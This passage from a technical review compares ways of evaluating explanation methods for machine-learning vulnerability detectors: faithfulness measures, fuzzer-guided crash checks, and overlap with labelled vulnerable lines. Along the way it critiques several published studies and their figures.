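| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 45.0% | 0.213 |
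| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 97.0% | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 49.1% | 0.185 |

Blurring a map adds no information about the network, yet it halved the average drop, improved the insertion and ROAD scores, and worsened the deletion score. A ranking based on any of these scores therefore partly reflects how fine-grained each method's maps are.

Average drop also rewards a method for marking every pixel as relevant. A map that gives every pixel a relevance of 1 leaves the picture unchanged, so its average drop is 0%, the best possible score. Setting one corner pixel to 0 would barely change the score. The best of the eight real methods scored 14.0%.

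The replacement method also matters. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of the eight explanation methods but the second-worst ROAD score. Vandersmissen and Oramas write that gradient-based methods tend to do well on both measures, but their ROAD figures show the opposite.

They also conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation, because the two scores correlated at about −0.64 to −0.72. This may overstate the conflict, because they appear to have compared scores across pictures. A picture that the network recognises confidently will tend to have high curves on both tests, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion.

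### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Deletion and insertion correspond to two questions about highlighted code. One is whether the verdict changes without the marked lines, and the other is whether those lines alone are enough to produce it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the loss from removing the marked lines as

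comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

where s is the classifier's score for its original verdict and R is the set of marked parts. Comprehensiveness should be high, and it is descriptive accuracy expressed as a drop. Sufficiency, which Rathee and colleagues also use, is the loss when only the marked lines remain, and it should be low. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

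The detector that looks for `strcpy` and `memcpy` gives an example:

| Marked lines | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| one `strcpy` | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| the `memcpy` | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| both `strcpy` calls | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Of the two one-line explanations, the `memcpy` does better on comprehensiveness and the `strcpy` does better on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because removing the `memcpy` lowers the score and a single `strcpy` is enough to trigger the alarm. In this case the conflict disappears if the explanation may mark two lines, because marking both `strcpy` calls does at least as well as either one-line explanation on both measures.

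A third measure, infidelity, uses the relevance scores themselves. It adds up the scores of whatever a researcher changes, compares the sum with the actual change in output, and averages the squared error. The result depends on which changes the researcher tries. Suppose two heatmaps both give the `memcpy` a score of 0.2, but the first gives the two `strcpy` calls 0.3 each and the second gives them 0. If the researcher removes one line at a time, the second heatmap predicts every change exactly, while the first has an average squared error of 0.06. If the researcher removes both `strcpy` calls together, the first heatmap is exactly right and the second has a squared error of 0.36.

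Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures fit a common form and differ in three respects: which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as a good response, and how they combine the results. They argue that the measures disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must make a true claim about the classifier, but highlighting a line does not specify the claim. It could mean that the verdict depends on the line or that the line is enough to produce the verdict.

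On this view, researchers should choose the measure that fits the explanation's use. A programmer who wants to know which edit would silence an alarm needs comprehensiveness. Someone who wants the shortest piece of code that triggers the alarm, perhaps to report a fault in the detector, needs sufficiency. Choosing by use is more helpful than looking for one correct measure, but it lets researchers pick whichever measure favours their preferred method. Stating the intended use before running the experiment would limit this.

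### When the macro is the right answer

Defenders of descriptive accuracy have a strong reply to the double-use argument. Warnecke and colleagues introduced the criterion to measure how well an explanation captures the features relevant to a prediction, not how well it locates a flaw. The invented detector flagged the function mainly because of the debug macro, which accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9 score. An explanation that marked only the faulty copy would misrepresent the detector.

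A test of what a classifier relied on has to use the classifier itself. An explanation method can still fail this test, because computing a gradient is different from deleting a feature. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP marked features whose removal had a real effect on the output.

Outside evidence cannot replace this test. Flawfinder, the rule-based scanner, reports the `memcpy` at line 31 of the Libxml2 function, which is where the program crashes. If someone presented that report as an explanation of ReVeal's verdict, it would score very well on closeness to the crash. But Flawfinder has no connection to ReVeal, so its report does not show how ReVeal reached its verdict.

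An explanation that faithfully shows a classifier's bad reasons also helps developers debug the classifier. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, count debugging among the main benefits of explanations. A developer who sees the macro marked in many functions knows what to fix in the training data.

Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where the law requires this kind of honesty. A US lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. One purpose of the rule is to discourage discrimination. If a lender's model had relied on a protected characteristic such as race, a notice that gave a sensible financial reason instead would defeat that purpose. The notice should name the characteristic, even though the characteristic has nothing to do with whether the applicant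 can repay.

This reply supports claims about faithfulness but not claims about veracity. Redundant evidence and unnatural inputs are still problems, but researchers can reduce them with better tests, whereas a better test would not make the macro part of the vulnerability. Researchers make claims about veracity when they use descriptive accuracy to recommend a method for locating vulnerabilities.

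An analyst reviewing alarms cares about both qualities. Suppose the invented detector also flags a harmless function that contains the macro, with a score of 0.8. The detector marks the macro, so the analyst can tell that the alarm has no good basis and correctly dismiss it. The detector also relies on the macro and marks it in the function with the faulty copy, but an analyst who dismisses that alarm will miss a real vulnerability.

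## Checking highlighted lines against real crashes

Crashes can be used to check explanations of a classifier, because where a program crashes on a given input doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. In 2023, Ganz and colleagues steered a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes, towards the lines that each explanation method had highlighted. They then checked how those lines related to the crashes.

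### From highlighted lines to a crash

The procedure has four steps:

1. A detector gives its verdict on a function.
2. An explanation method produces a heatmap for this verdict, and the researchers take the ten lines with the highest scores.
3. A directed fuzzer runs the whole program and searches for inputs that reach those lines.
4. A debugger replays every input that crashed the program and pauses whenever the program reaches one of the ten lines.

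The directed fuzzer was AFLGo, which builds on an undirected fuzzer called AFL. AFL starts with one or more sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps the variants that take the program down a new path. Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo also calculates how far each part of the program is from the target lines, counting along the branches inside functions and the calls between them. According to Ganz's dissertation, AFLGo first makes similar numbers of variants from all its inputs, then gradually makes more from the inputs that bring the program close to a target.

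The researchers compiled each program with address sanitizer, which adds checks to the code and stops the program when it breaks a memory rule. Without these checks, a small overflow might corrupt memory and go unnoticed.

Ganz and colleagues call this strategy incomplete but sound. It is incomplete because a fuzzer will miss some flaws, and sound because any crash it triggers is real.

### Three measures

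M1 is the number of unique crashes and hangs divided by the number of unique paths the fuzzer has found. Dividing by paths corrects for aimless searches, which cover more code and so run into more crashes unrelated to the flaw. A run that finds 4 crashes on 100 paths has a better M1 (4%) than one that finds 10 crashes on 500 paths (2%).

M2 is the average share of highlighted lines that the program executes before it crashes. M3 is the average distance from those executed lines to the crash site, so lower is better. Ganz and colleagues define M3 as a number of executed statements but report it in seconds, which is a different measure because a single statement that reads a file can take longer than thousands of additions.

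In the Libxml2 overflow, the program always runs lines 6, 8, 14, 23 and 26 before it crashes at line 31, and it never reaches line 32. M2 would therefore be 100% for SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer and LineVul. It would be 50% for GradCAM, which marked lines 23 and 32.

M3 is harder to apply to this example. LineVul marked the crash site, at a distance of 0, but it also marked line 14, and the program counts through more than two billion characters between that line and the crash. If distance is measured in statements, line 14 alone would make LineVul's average distance very large. SmoothGrad's line 6 runs once for each of those characters, so it is extremely far from the crash the first time it runs and very close the last time. Ganz and colleagues do not specify which of these distances to use.

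They predict, but have not shown, that a fuzzer would reveal GNNExplainer's explanation as the best of the three for ReVeal. A fuzzer working from small documents seems unlikely to build such a long string in an hour, and CVE-2016-1834 is not among the seven flaws they later timed.

Their other example is an eight-line program that stores three numbers and asks the user for a position in the list. If the position is valid, line 6 prints the number there. If not, line 8 tries to print it anyway and the program crashes. Marking lines 7 and 8 gives an M1 close to 1, because every path through them crashes. According to the paper, the best choice for M2 also includes lines 1 to 4, although the program never executes lines 1 and 2, which only load a library and set a naming rule. That choice leaves out line 5, which the program executes every time to choose between the branches.

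Even without these slips, M2 rewards lines that run whether or not the program crashes. In `xmlStrncat`, the three checks at lines 14, 17 and 20 would score 100% but be almost no use to an analyst. A method that always marked the first ten lines of a function might do well on M2, much as a method that always marks one line does well on sparsity. M3 would penalise it somewhat, which is a good reason to read M2 and M3 together.

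### The experiment

Ganz and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, GradCAM, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on two detectors, Devign and ReVeal. They also tested LineVul and VulDeeLocator with their built-in explanations. For test programs, they took versions with known flaws from the histories of three projects, 65 from Libxml2, 69 from Libming (a library for Flash files) and 8 from Giflib (a library for GIF images). They kept all three programs out of the training data they assembled.

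Each fuzzing run lasted one hour, and the researchers repeated the experiments five times. They used four baselines. The first gave AFLGo random target lines from functions known to contain a flaw, a demanding comparison because the targets were already in the right function. The second was AFL without targets, and the other two took their targets from the rule-based scanners Flawfinder and Cppcheck.

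One hour and five runs are low by the standards of fuzzing research. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), which Ganz and colleagues cite for their five runs, recommends at least 24 hours or a justification for less. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reports that the 2018 paper recommends 30 runs, but that none of the studies it lists followed this. The 2023 paper's justification for the shorter time would be that the crash curves flattened within the hour.

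### Did the lines lead the fuzzer to crashes?

In a separate test with a 24-hour limit, the researchers timed how long it took to reproduce seven known flaws. When the fuzzer targeted the lines SmoothGrad highlighted for Devign, it was 1.9 to 4.9 times as fast as AFL on six of the flaws. It reproduced the seventh, in Libming, in three and a half hours, while AFL did not reproduce it within the limit.

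Highlighted lines can speed up a fuzzer by a useful amount. The timings are much weaker evidence that SmoothGrad chose the right lines, because AFL had no target lines. Random lines from the same functions might have produced much of the speed-up, and the timings do not include that comparison.

The M1 results do include it. M1 rises during the hour, so Ganz and colleagues fitted the curve

f(t) = a · log(t) + b

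to each combination of program, detector and explanation method, and compared the values of a. A higher a means that crashes per path rose faster. They ignored b, the starting level, because AFLGo has hardly begun to aim when it finds its first crashes.

| Program | Detector | Highest slope a | Second highest | Random lines | AFL, no targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libming | Devign | GNNExplainer 2.15 | SmoothGrad 2.14 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
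| Libming | ReVeal | SmoothGrad 2.16 | GradCAM 2.09 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| Libxml2 | Devign | GNNExplainer 0.48 | SmoothGrad and GradCAM 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Libxml2 | ReVeal | PGExplainer 0.37 | GradCAM 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Giflib | Devign | GNNExplainer 0.73 | SmoothGrad 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Giflib | ReVeal | GradCAM 0.94 | GNNExplainer 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The two graph-specific methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, won four of the six settings, which Ganz and colleagues count in favour of graph-specific methods. But only four methods were compared, and if each were equally likely to win each setting, the two graph-specific ones would win at least four settings about a third of the time. Two of the wins are by 0.01 and 0.02, and Ganz and colleagues give no measure of spread for the slopes.

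GNNExplainer's results on Libxml2 varied greatly with the detector. Its slope was 0.48 with Devign, by far the highest, but only 0.21 with ReVeal, which was the lowest of the four methods, below random lines and equal to AFL without targets. On Giflib, AFL did better than three of the eight combinations of detector and method, and much better than random lines. The paper suggests that Devign's generally poor performance on Giflib may explain this. Giflib also contributed only eight flawed versions.

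The slope alone can also underrate a method that finds crashes early. A method that reached 5% crashes per path in the first minute and stayed there would have a slope near 0. This may be why the paper describes random lines as beating SmoothGrad and PGExplainer on Libming with Devign, although random lines have a slope of 1.98, compared with 2.14 for SmoothGrad and 2.00 for PGExplainer.

In his dissertation, Ganz later reduced M1 to one figure per method and concluded that LineVul and VulDeeLocator "underperform heavily". They scored 1.04 and 1.02, compared with 1.96 to 2.15 for the four separate methods. The gap looks like the result of an arithmetic error. Each separate method has six slopes because it ran with two detectors on three programs, while LineVul and VulDeeLocator have three slopes each. The figures for the separate methods match the sum of their six slopes divided by three.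 Dividing by six gives 0.98 to 1.07, about the same as LineVul and VulDeeLocator.

Three of the names also appear to be in the wrong rows. The dissertation gives PGExplainer the highest figure, but PGExplainer's slopes have the lowest average of the four methods (0.98) and GNNExplainer's have the highest (1.07). The 2023 paper also ranks PGExplainer best on average crashes per path, which the slopes do not support.

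### Lines on the way to the crash

The clearest differences between the methods are in M2 and M3:

| Source of the lines | Highlighted lines executed (M2, higher is better) | Distance to crash (M3, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% ± 0.22 | 0.084 s ± 0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% ± 0.13 | 0.077 s ± 0.003 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% ± 0.14 | 0.094 s ± 0.002 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% ± 0.37 | 0.088 s ± 0.010 |
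| LineVul | 9.97% ± 0.16 | 0.084 s ± 0.003 |
| GradCAM | 9.26% ± 0.05 | 0.097 s ± 0.006 |
| Random lines | 8.21% ± 0.40 | 0.124 s ± 0.014 |

Every method's lines did better than random lines on both measures, and GNNExplainer's ran almost twice as often as random ones. GNNExplainer's lead on M2 was far larger than the variation between runs. SmoothGrad had the best distance, but PGExplainer's distance varied too much to distinguish it from SmoothGrad's or GNNExplainer's.

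The shares are low. If each crash has ten highlighted lines, about 1.5 of GNNExplainer's lines ran before the crash, compared with 0.8 of the random ones. Perhaps most highlighted lines were on branches the program did not take, or many crashes happened without the program entering the explained function. For example, if the program ran eight of the ten lines in a fifth of the crashes and none in the rest, M2 would be 16%, even though the explanation was good and the fuzzer had simply kept finding other bugs. A poor explanation could produce the same average. Reporting M2 only for crashes that pass through the explained function would distinguish these cases.

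M3 has a related weakness, because it measures only the highlighted lines that ran. A method that highlighted one line next to the crash and nine lines that never ran would have an excellent distance. Ganz and colleagues therefore plot M2 against M3 and look for methods that no other method beats on both. GNNExplainer is one of these for both detectors, Devign and ReVeal. It did best on both measures with ReVeal, while SmoothGrad had a shorter distance with Devign.

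Some of the paper's comparisons go further than its figures support. It ranks LineVul and VulDeeLocator above PGExplainer, but LineVul has a slightly lower M2 than PGExplainer and VulDeeLocator has a longer distance. It also says in one place that all methods beat random lines on M2, and in another that GradCAM did worse than random lines with Devign. The table, which gives one figure per method, puts GradCAM about one percentage point above random lines.

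On this evidence, GNNExplainer is a reasonable first choice for an analyst using one of these graph detectors. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that graph-specific methods highlight vulnerabilities best, because SmoothGrad, which is not graph-specific, beat the graph-specific PGExplainer on both M2 and M3.

### Sparsity compared with the crash results

Ranking the methods by sparsity gives a very different order. PGExplainer was the sparsest on every program with both detectors, with about 95% to 98% of lines scoring below 0.5. GNNExplainer, whose lines ran most often, was among the least sparse, with only about 75% below 0.5. Choosing by sparsity would therefore have favored PGExplainer over the method with the best M2.

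Ganz and colleagues go further and write that the sparsest and least sparse methods perform "exactly counter-factually" on the crash measures. In other words, sparsity and veracity run in opposite directions. Ranking the four separate methods from best (1) to worst (4) gives a simple test of this:

| Method | Sparsity | Lines executed (M2) | Distance to crash (M3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
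| SmoothGrad | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GradCAM | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GNNExplainer | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The sparser method did worse in four of the six pairs on the crash measure M2 and in three of the six on M3, about what one would expect if the rankings were unrelated. If the orders were opposite, it would do worse in every pair. SmoothGrad is the clearest exception, since the paper names it as one of the two sparsest methods and it also has the shortest distance. LineVul is another, since it was among the least sparse but only GradCAM had a lower M2.

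The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that sparsity did not predict how well the methods would do on real crashes. This makes sparsity a poor way to choose between them, but it is not a reason to prefer a dense heatmap.

Sparsity and the crash measures also need not have a fixed relation in this experiment, because the fuzzer receives only the top ten lines, while sparsity depends on the sizes of all the scores. Suppose a function has 80 lines, of which one scores 1.0, nineteen score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest score below 0.5. Its sparsity is 0.75, like GNNExplainer's. Squaring every score pushes the nineteen below 0.5 and raises the sparsity to 0.99. The lines stay in the same order, so the targets, the crashes and all three crash measures would not change.

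The paper's suggestion that M2 and M3 also describe sparsity is misleading, because with ten lines chosen per function, they measure how relevant and how close those lines are, not how few there are.

The comparison with descriptive accuracy is also mixed. GradCAM and SmoothGrad had the highest descriptive accuracy on ReVeal, but Ganz and colleagues conclude from the crash results that the lines these methods highlight are unrelated to the actual vulnerability. This is hard to accept for SmoothGrad, which came second on M2 and first on M3. It is more plausible for GradCAM, which came last on both, although GradCAM's lines for ReVeal produced the steepest slope on Giflib.

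GradCAM's results would also make sense if ReVeal relied on lines with little connection to the flaw and GradCAM reported them correctly. Comparing highlighted lines with crashes tests the detector and the explanation method together, so a poor M2 could come from a bad explanation or from a good explanation of a bad detector.

The paper also defends the crash measures by saying that their results are more "diverse and consistent" than those of the intrinsic criteria. Diversity is a weak argument, since a noisy measure also gives methods different scores. Consistency would be a better one, but the method that scored best on M1 changed with the detector on all three programs. The strongest argument is that a crash comes from running the program, so the check does not rely on the classifier being explained.

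### What a crash can and cannot confirm

A highlighted line may be correct even if the fuzzer never produces a crash there. The code may be unreachable, or it may lie behind a check that random changes to the input rarely pass, such as a checksum. A correct explanation then gets no credit. Language models can also fail to trigger real bugs. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests them on this task, and thirteen of its challenges contain confirmed vulnerabilities that none of the three tested models triggered.

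Other flaws never cause a crash. With the Openfire flaw, for example, the server carries out the attacker's request normally. Ganz and colleagues compiled 58 types of weakness from earlier studies and marked which ones fuzzers find and which ones learned detectors find. The detectors find 38 of them, and fuzzers also find 26 of those 38, so crashes could in principle be used to check most of what the detectors look for. The other 12 include command injection and missing access control, which are among the more serious flaws an attacker can use.

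This experiment could not check all of those 26 either. The researchers used only address sanitizer, and seven of the 26, including integer overflow, are listed as needing a different sanitizer.

The choice of sanitizer can change which explanation looks better, even for the same code and flaw. With address sanitizer, the Libxml2 program stops at line 31. But the counter overflows much earlier, at line 6, and C does not define the result of a signed overflow. A sanitizer for undefined behaviour, set to stop at the first error, would halt the program at line 6, which SmoothGrad marked. The program would never reach line 26, which GNNExplainer marked.

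An explanation scores higher on M3 when the lines it highlights are closer to the crash site. Ganz and colleagues reason that an analyst who starts near the crash has less code to read before finding the cause. That is sensible if the analyst does not know where the program fails. But once a fuzzer has produced the crash, a debugger can show where it happened, so an explanation that marks the distant cause would help the analyst more.

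A crash near a highlighted line may also come from a different flaw. Ganz and colleagues accept this but expect it to be rare, given the high performance of current detectors. But their own detectors were right on 70% (Devign) and 78% (ReVeal) of test functions. The argument also relies on the classifier, while crashes were meant to provide a check that didn't. They add that any defect near a suspected vulnerability deserves investigation. An analyst would probably agree, but such a defect does not confirm the explanation.

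Crash counts can also misstate the number of bugs. AFLGo treats two crashes as different if they reached different branches, so it can count one bug several times. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* found that such rules can greatly overstate the number of bugs and can also merge separate bugs into one. M1 divides by the number of paths, which does not correct either error unless both happen at the same rate for every method.

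Better markers of success could remove some of these problems. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes Magma, a collection of programs for testing fuzzers. Its developers inserted checks called canaries, which record when an input triggers a particular known flaw, whether or not the program crashes. Repeating the 2023 experiment on Magma would show whether the fuzzer had triggered the flaw that the detector flagged or a different one. But this would require programs whose flaws people have already located, and fuzzing was attractive because it doesn't need that knowledge. Researchers who know where the flaws are can also compare the highlighted lines with those locations directly, as in *Beyond Fidelity* (2024).

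Ganz and colleagues advise against using their method when programs are small, samples are few or time is short, because the fuzzer may not confirm enough bugs. In these cases they recommend inspecting the explanations by hand rather than relying on intrinsic criteria.

### Later work with crashes

A team that includes Ganz has since studied a closely related question on a much larger scale. In *SoK*, Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing targets for a directed fuzzer, using 1,621 crashes they reproduced in 97 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. They ranked all the functions in a program by each selection method and checked how high each method placed the functions in the crash's stack trace, the list of functions still active when the program fails. They did not run a fuzzer towards each set of targets.

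In their metric, a function from the stack trace scores 1/log₂(i + 1) at rank i, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. They divide the total by the total for a perfect ranking. Since only some of the functions in a stack trace are faulty, they calculated one version in which a method must find them all for full credit and another in which it must find only the first.

When methods could select at least 25 functions, ReVeal did significantly better than Cppcheck and random selection. This agrees with the 2023 finding that learned detectors are better than rule-based tools at guiding a fuzzer to crashes. LineVul did no better than random selection. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that it had learned to rely on code formatting.

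The best selection methods used no learning. One of them, Leopard-V, adds up simple counts such as the number of parameters, pointer operations and nested control structures. The function it ranked first was in the stack trace for 13% of crashes. The 2023 study had no baseline of this kind. One such baseline would mark the ten lines with the most pointer operations in each function. It would take almost no computation, and an explanation method that could not beat it on M2 and M3 would be of little use for fuzzing.

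Weissberg and colleagues worked with whole functions and tested no explanation methods, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 2023 rankings. They also acknowledge that the stack trace, their reference, may not include the root cause of a crash. In the Libxml2 overflow, for example, the counter overflows in `xmlStrlen`, but that function has returned by the time `xmlStrncat` crashes, so it is missing from the trace. The breakpoints in the 2023 study would still record that the program had passed through `xmlStrlen`.

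*Attention Distance* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used line scores to guide a fuzzer more directly. AFLGo normally measures distance by the program's structure, and the paper found that this puts many places equally far from the target. For one flaw in Libming's `swftophp` tool, 56% of the 290 distances had the same value. AFLGo may therefore search in nearly the same way for two explanation methods that mark different lines in the same function. This could help explain why the M1 slopes on Libming were so close.

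They replaced these distances with ones based on LineVul's attention scores and left the rest of AFLGo unchanged. Across 38 reproductions of known vulnerabilities, the fuzzer became 3.43 times as efficient on average. In one program, only some of the 23 parallel branches out of a function led to the flaw. Unmodified AFLGo rated several branches as equally close, while the attention scores favoured the path that triggers the crash, and the fuzzer reproduced the crash 4.73 times as fast.

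This may be consistent with LineVul's failure in the larger comparison, because the tasks differed. Wang and colleagues gave the fuzzer a known target and used the scores only to choose a route to it, whereas Weissberg and colleagues used LineVul to pick the right function out of a whole program. Line scores may be useful for the first task even if the detector's verdicts are useless for the second.

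*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* mentions the 2023 criteria among techniques that could help researchers choose an explanation method before using it to assess a detector. None of these later studies repeated the fuzzing comparison of explanation methods, so the rankings from that comparison appear to rest on a single experiment with three programs.

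## Checking highlighted lines against known vulnerable lines

If researchers know which lines of a function are vulnerable, they can compare those lines with the ones an explanation highlights. They don't have to run the program, so this check also works for flaws that never cause a crash. However, it is only as accurate as the labels that mark the vulnerable lines, and most of those labels come from patches.

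### Measures of overlap

*Beyond Fidelity* measures overlap as coverage:

coverage = |E ∩ V| / |V|,

where E is the set of tokens or graph nodes that the explanation marks, and V is the set that belongs to the labelled statements. The paper calculates coverage for two kinds of statement. A triggering statement is where the flaw takes effect, and a fixing statement is one that the repair changes.

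One of its examples comes from SARD, a public collection of test programs with known weaknesses. Line 3 reserves 50 characters for a string called `data`, and lines 4 and 5 fill it. Line 9 is the triggering line because it copies 99 characters out of `data` and so reads past the end. Lines 3 to 5 are fixing lines because the official repair enlarges `data` to 100 characters. An explanation that marks lines 3 and 9 covers the only triggering line and a third of the fixing lines.

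Coverage does not penalize wrong lines, so highlighting the whole function gives a perfect score. Coverage is therefore only useful for comparing explanations of equal size.

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* proposes a measure called Detection Alignment (DA), which does penalise wrong lines. Each line l has a relevance score r between 0 and 1, and a label g that is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. Then

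DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ).

For a vulnerable line, the minimum is its score and the maximum is 1. For any other line, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is its score. The formula therefore simplifies to

DA = total score of the vulnerable lines / (number of vulnerable lines + total score of the other lines).

The paper's opening example is a function from BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ code from 348 open-source projects. The vulnerability is in line 4. A detector built on CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code, correctly flags the function, but its prediction depends on lines 3 and 5. Suppose line 3 scores 1.0, line 5 scores 0.8, line 4 scores 0.1 and the rest score 0. DA is 0.1 / (1 + 1.8), or about 0.04. Coverage is 0 if the explanation can mark only two lines and 1 if it can mark three.

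An analyst who looked at lines 3 and 5 would also see line 4, so these scores understate how useful the explanation is for finding the bug. The low DA is fairer as a test of the detector because, if the explanation is faithful, the detector based its correct verdict on the wrong lines.

DA also depends on sparsity. Suppose a 20-line function has one vulnerable line, which scores 1.0, while the other 19 lines score 0.3 each. The explanation ranks the vulnerable line first, but DA is only 0.15. Squaring every score keeps the order of the lines and raises DA to 0.37. A low DA can therefore result from a dense heatmap, even when the vulnerable line has the highest score.

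### Do faithful methods find the right lines?

*Beyond Fidelity* tested ten explanation methods, five on graph-based detectors and five on token-based ones. The seven detectors included Devign, ReVeal and VulDeePecker. The researchers used programs from SARD and BigVul and explained only the vulnerable code that a detector had correctly flagged. They measured fidelity as descriptive accuracy, expressed as a drop in the detector's score, so higher is better.

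The table gives results on SARD for the seven highest-ranked tokens. SySeVR is a recurrent network that extends VulDeePecker. DeepLift, which is related to LRP, compares the input with a neutral reference. The last row gives the coverage if all seven tokens belonged to fixing statements. It is below 1 because these statements can contain more than seven tokens.

| Method | SySeVR: fidelity | SySeVR: fixing coverage | VulDeePecker: fidelity | VulDeePecker: fixing coverage |
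|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Best possible | – | 0.86 | – | 0.83 |

On SySeVR, DeepLift had the lowest fidelity of the five methods but the highest coverage. On VulDeePecker, DeepLift had the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage, while SHAP had the second-lowest fidelity and the highest coverage. Someone choosing a method by fidelity would have picked LIME both times and missed the best method for finding the fix. Most methods beat random tokens, but none came near the best possible coverage.

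The graph-based detectors gave similar results. DeepLift had the highest fidelity on ReVeal and DeepWuKong, another graph network, but it found fewer triggering statements than random selection. GradCAM had much lower fidelity but found the most triggering statements, about 80% on DeepWuKong. On BigVul, all five graph methods found fewer fixing statements than random selection when they explained ReVeal and Devign.

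A method that produced pure noise would do about as well as random selection. Doing consistently worse means that something draws relevance away from the labelled lines. It could be the detector or the explanation method.

### Results for detectors based on language models

*Beyond Fidelity* left out detectors built on pretrained language models. The Detection Alignment study tested three: CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small. The researchers trained each on three datasets and tested all nine versions on BigVul functions, of which 1,055 were vulnerable. They computed relevance from attention in the first and last layers, with Integrated Gradients, and with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

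The F1 score in the table below combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Training data | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, AttnLRP | DA, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5-Small | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
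| CodeBERT | BigVul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| CodeT5-Small | Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

All of these DA values are low, but the study has no random baseline to compare them with. A flat heatmap that gives every line a score of 1 can serve as a rough baseline, because its DA equals the share of lines that are vulnerable. The median share in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%, so a flat heatmap would score 0.07 on a typical function, not far below the best detectors' scores.

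The study also gives a DA of 0 to every vulnerable function that the detector misses, so the average DA partly measures how well the detector finds vulnerable functions. This may explain why the detectors with the worst F1 have some of the highest DA values. A detector that flagged every function in the test set would miss no vulnerable functions and have an F1 of about 0.11. The versions trained on Devign have almost exactly that F1. The researchers found a correlation of −0.61 between F1 and DA, but it was not statistically significant.

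They reported no fidelity or sparsity scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the more faithful methods found more of the vulnerable lines. They consider AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients more reliable than attention, but on the two detectors with the highest F1, both methods had a lower DA than first-layer attention.

In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski also explained LineVul on BigVul with a form of Integrated Gradients. They found that 62% of the vulnerable lines contributed to LineVul's correct predictions, which looks much better than the DA of 0.096 for nearly the same combination.

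The two figures differ because Al Debeyan and colleagues counted a line as contributing if its total relevance was above zero, and did not penalise wrong lines. A heatmap with a small positive score on every line would therefore get 100%. They also write that in the remaining 38% of cases (43% in their abstract) LineVul's predictions did not rest on the vulnerable lines, but this is a share of lines, not of predictions. A function with two vulnerable lines could have one that contributed and one that did not. They did not report a fidelity score.

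Marchetto applied SHAP to Java versions of VulDeePecker and to JavaBert, a transformer, in *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?* (2024). He measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable statements found and the share of other statements left out, so guessing scores 0.5. JavaBert scored 0.95 at recognising vulnerable functions but only 0.51 to 0.56 at finding the vulnerable statements in them. VulDeePecker scored 0.67 for functions and 0.51 to 0.53 for statements.

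Marchetto also tried two ways of setting the threshold for highlighting a statement. On VulDeePecker, one highlighted 69% of the statements and the other 29%. The second was much sparser, but its balanced accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.51. Marchetto finds it promising that the highlighted statements were close to the vulnerable ones SHAP missed, at most nine statements away on average. This is weak evidence, because when a method highlights a third to two thirds of a function, some highlighted statement is nearly always close by.

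None of these studies tested a large general-purpose language model that identifies the vulnerable line in its written answer. Such an answer contains no relevance scores. Researchers could still measure its coverage, but they could measure its sparsity only by counting the lines it identifies. To test fidelity, they could remove the identified line and ask the model again.

### Separating detector faults from explanation faults

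Low overlap has at least three possible causes. The detector may rely on irrelevant lines, the explanation method may misidentify the lines the detector relies on, or the label may be wrong. An overlap score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

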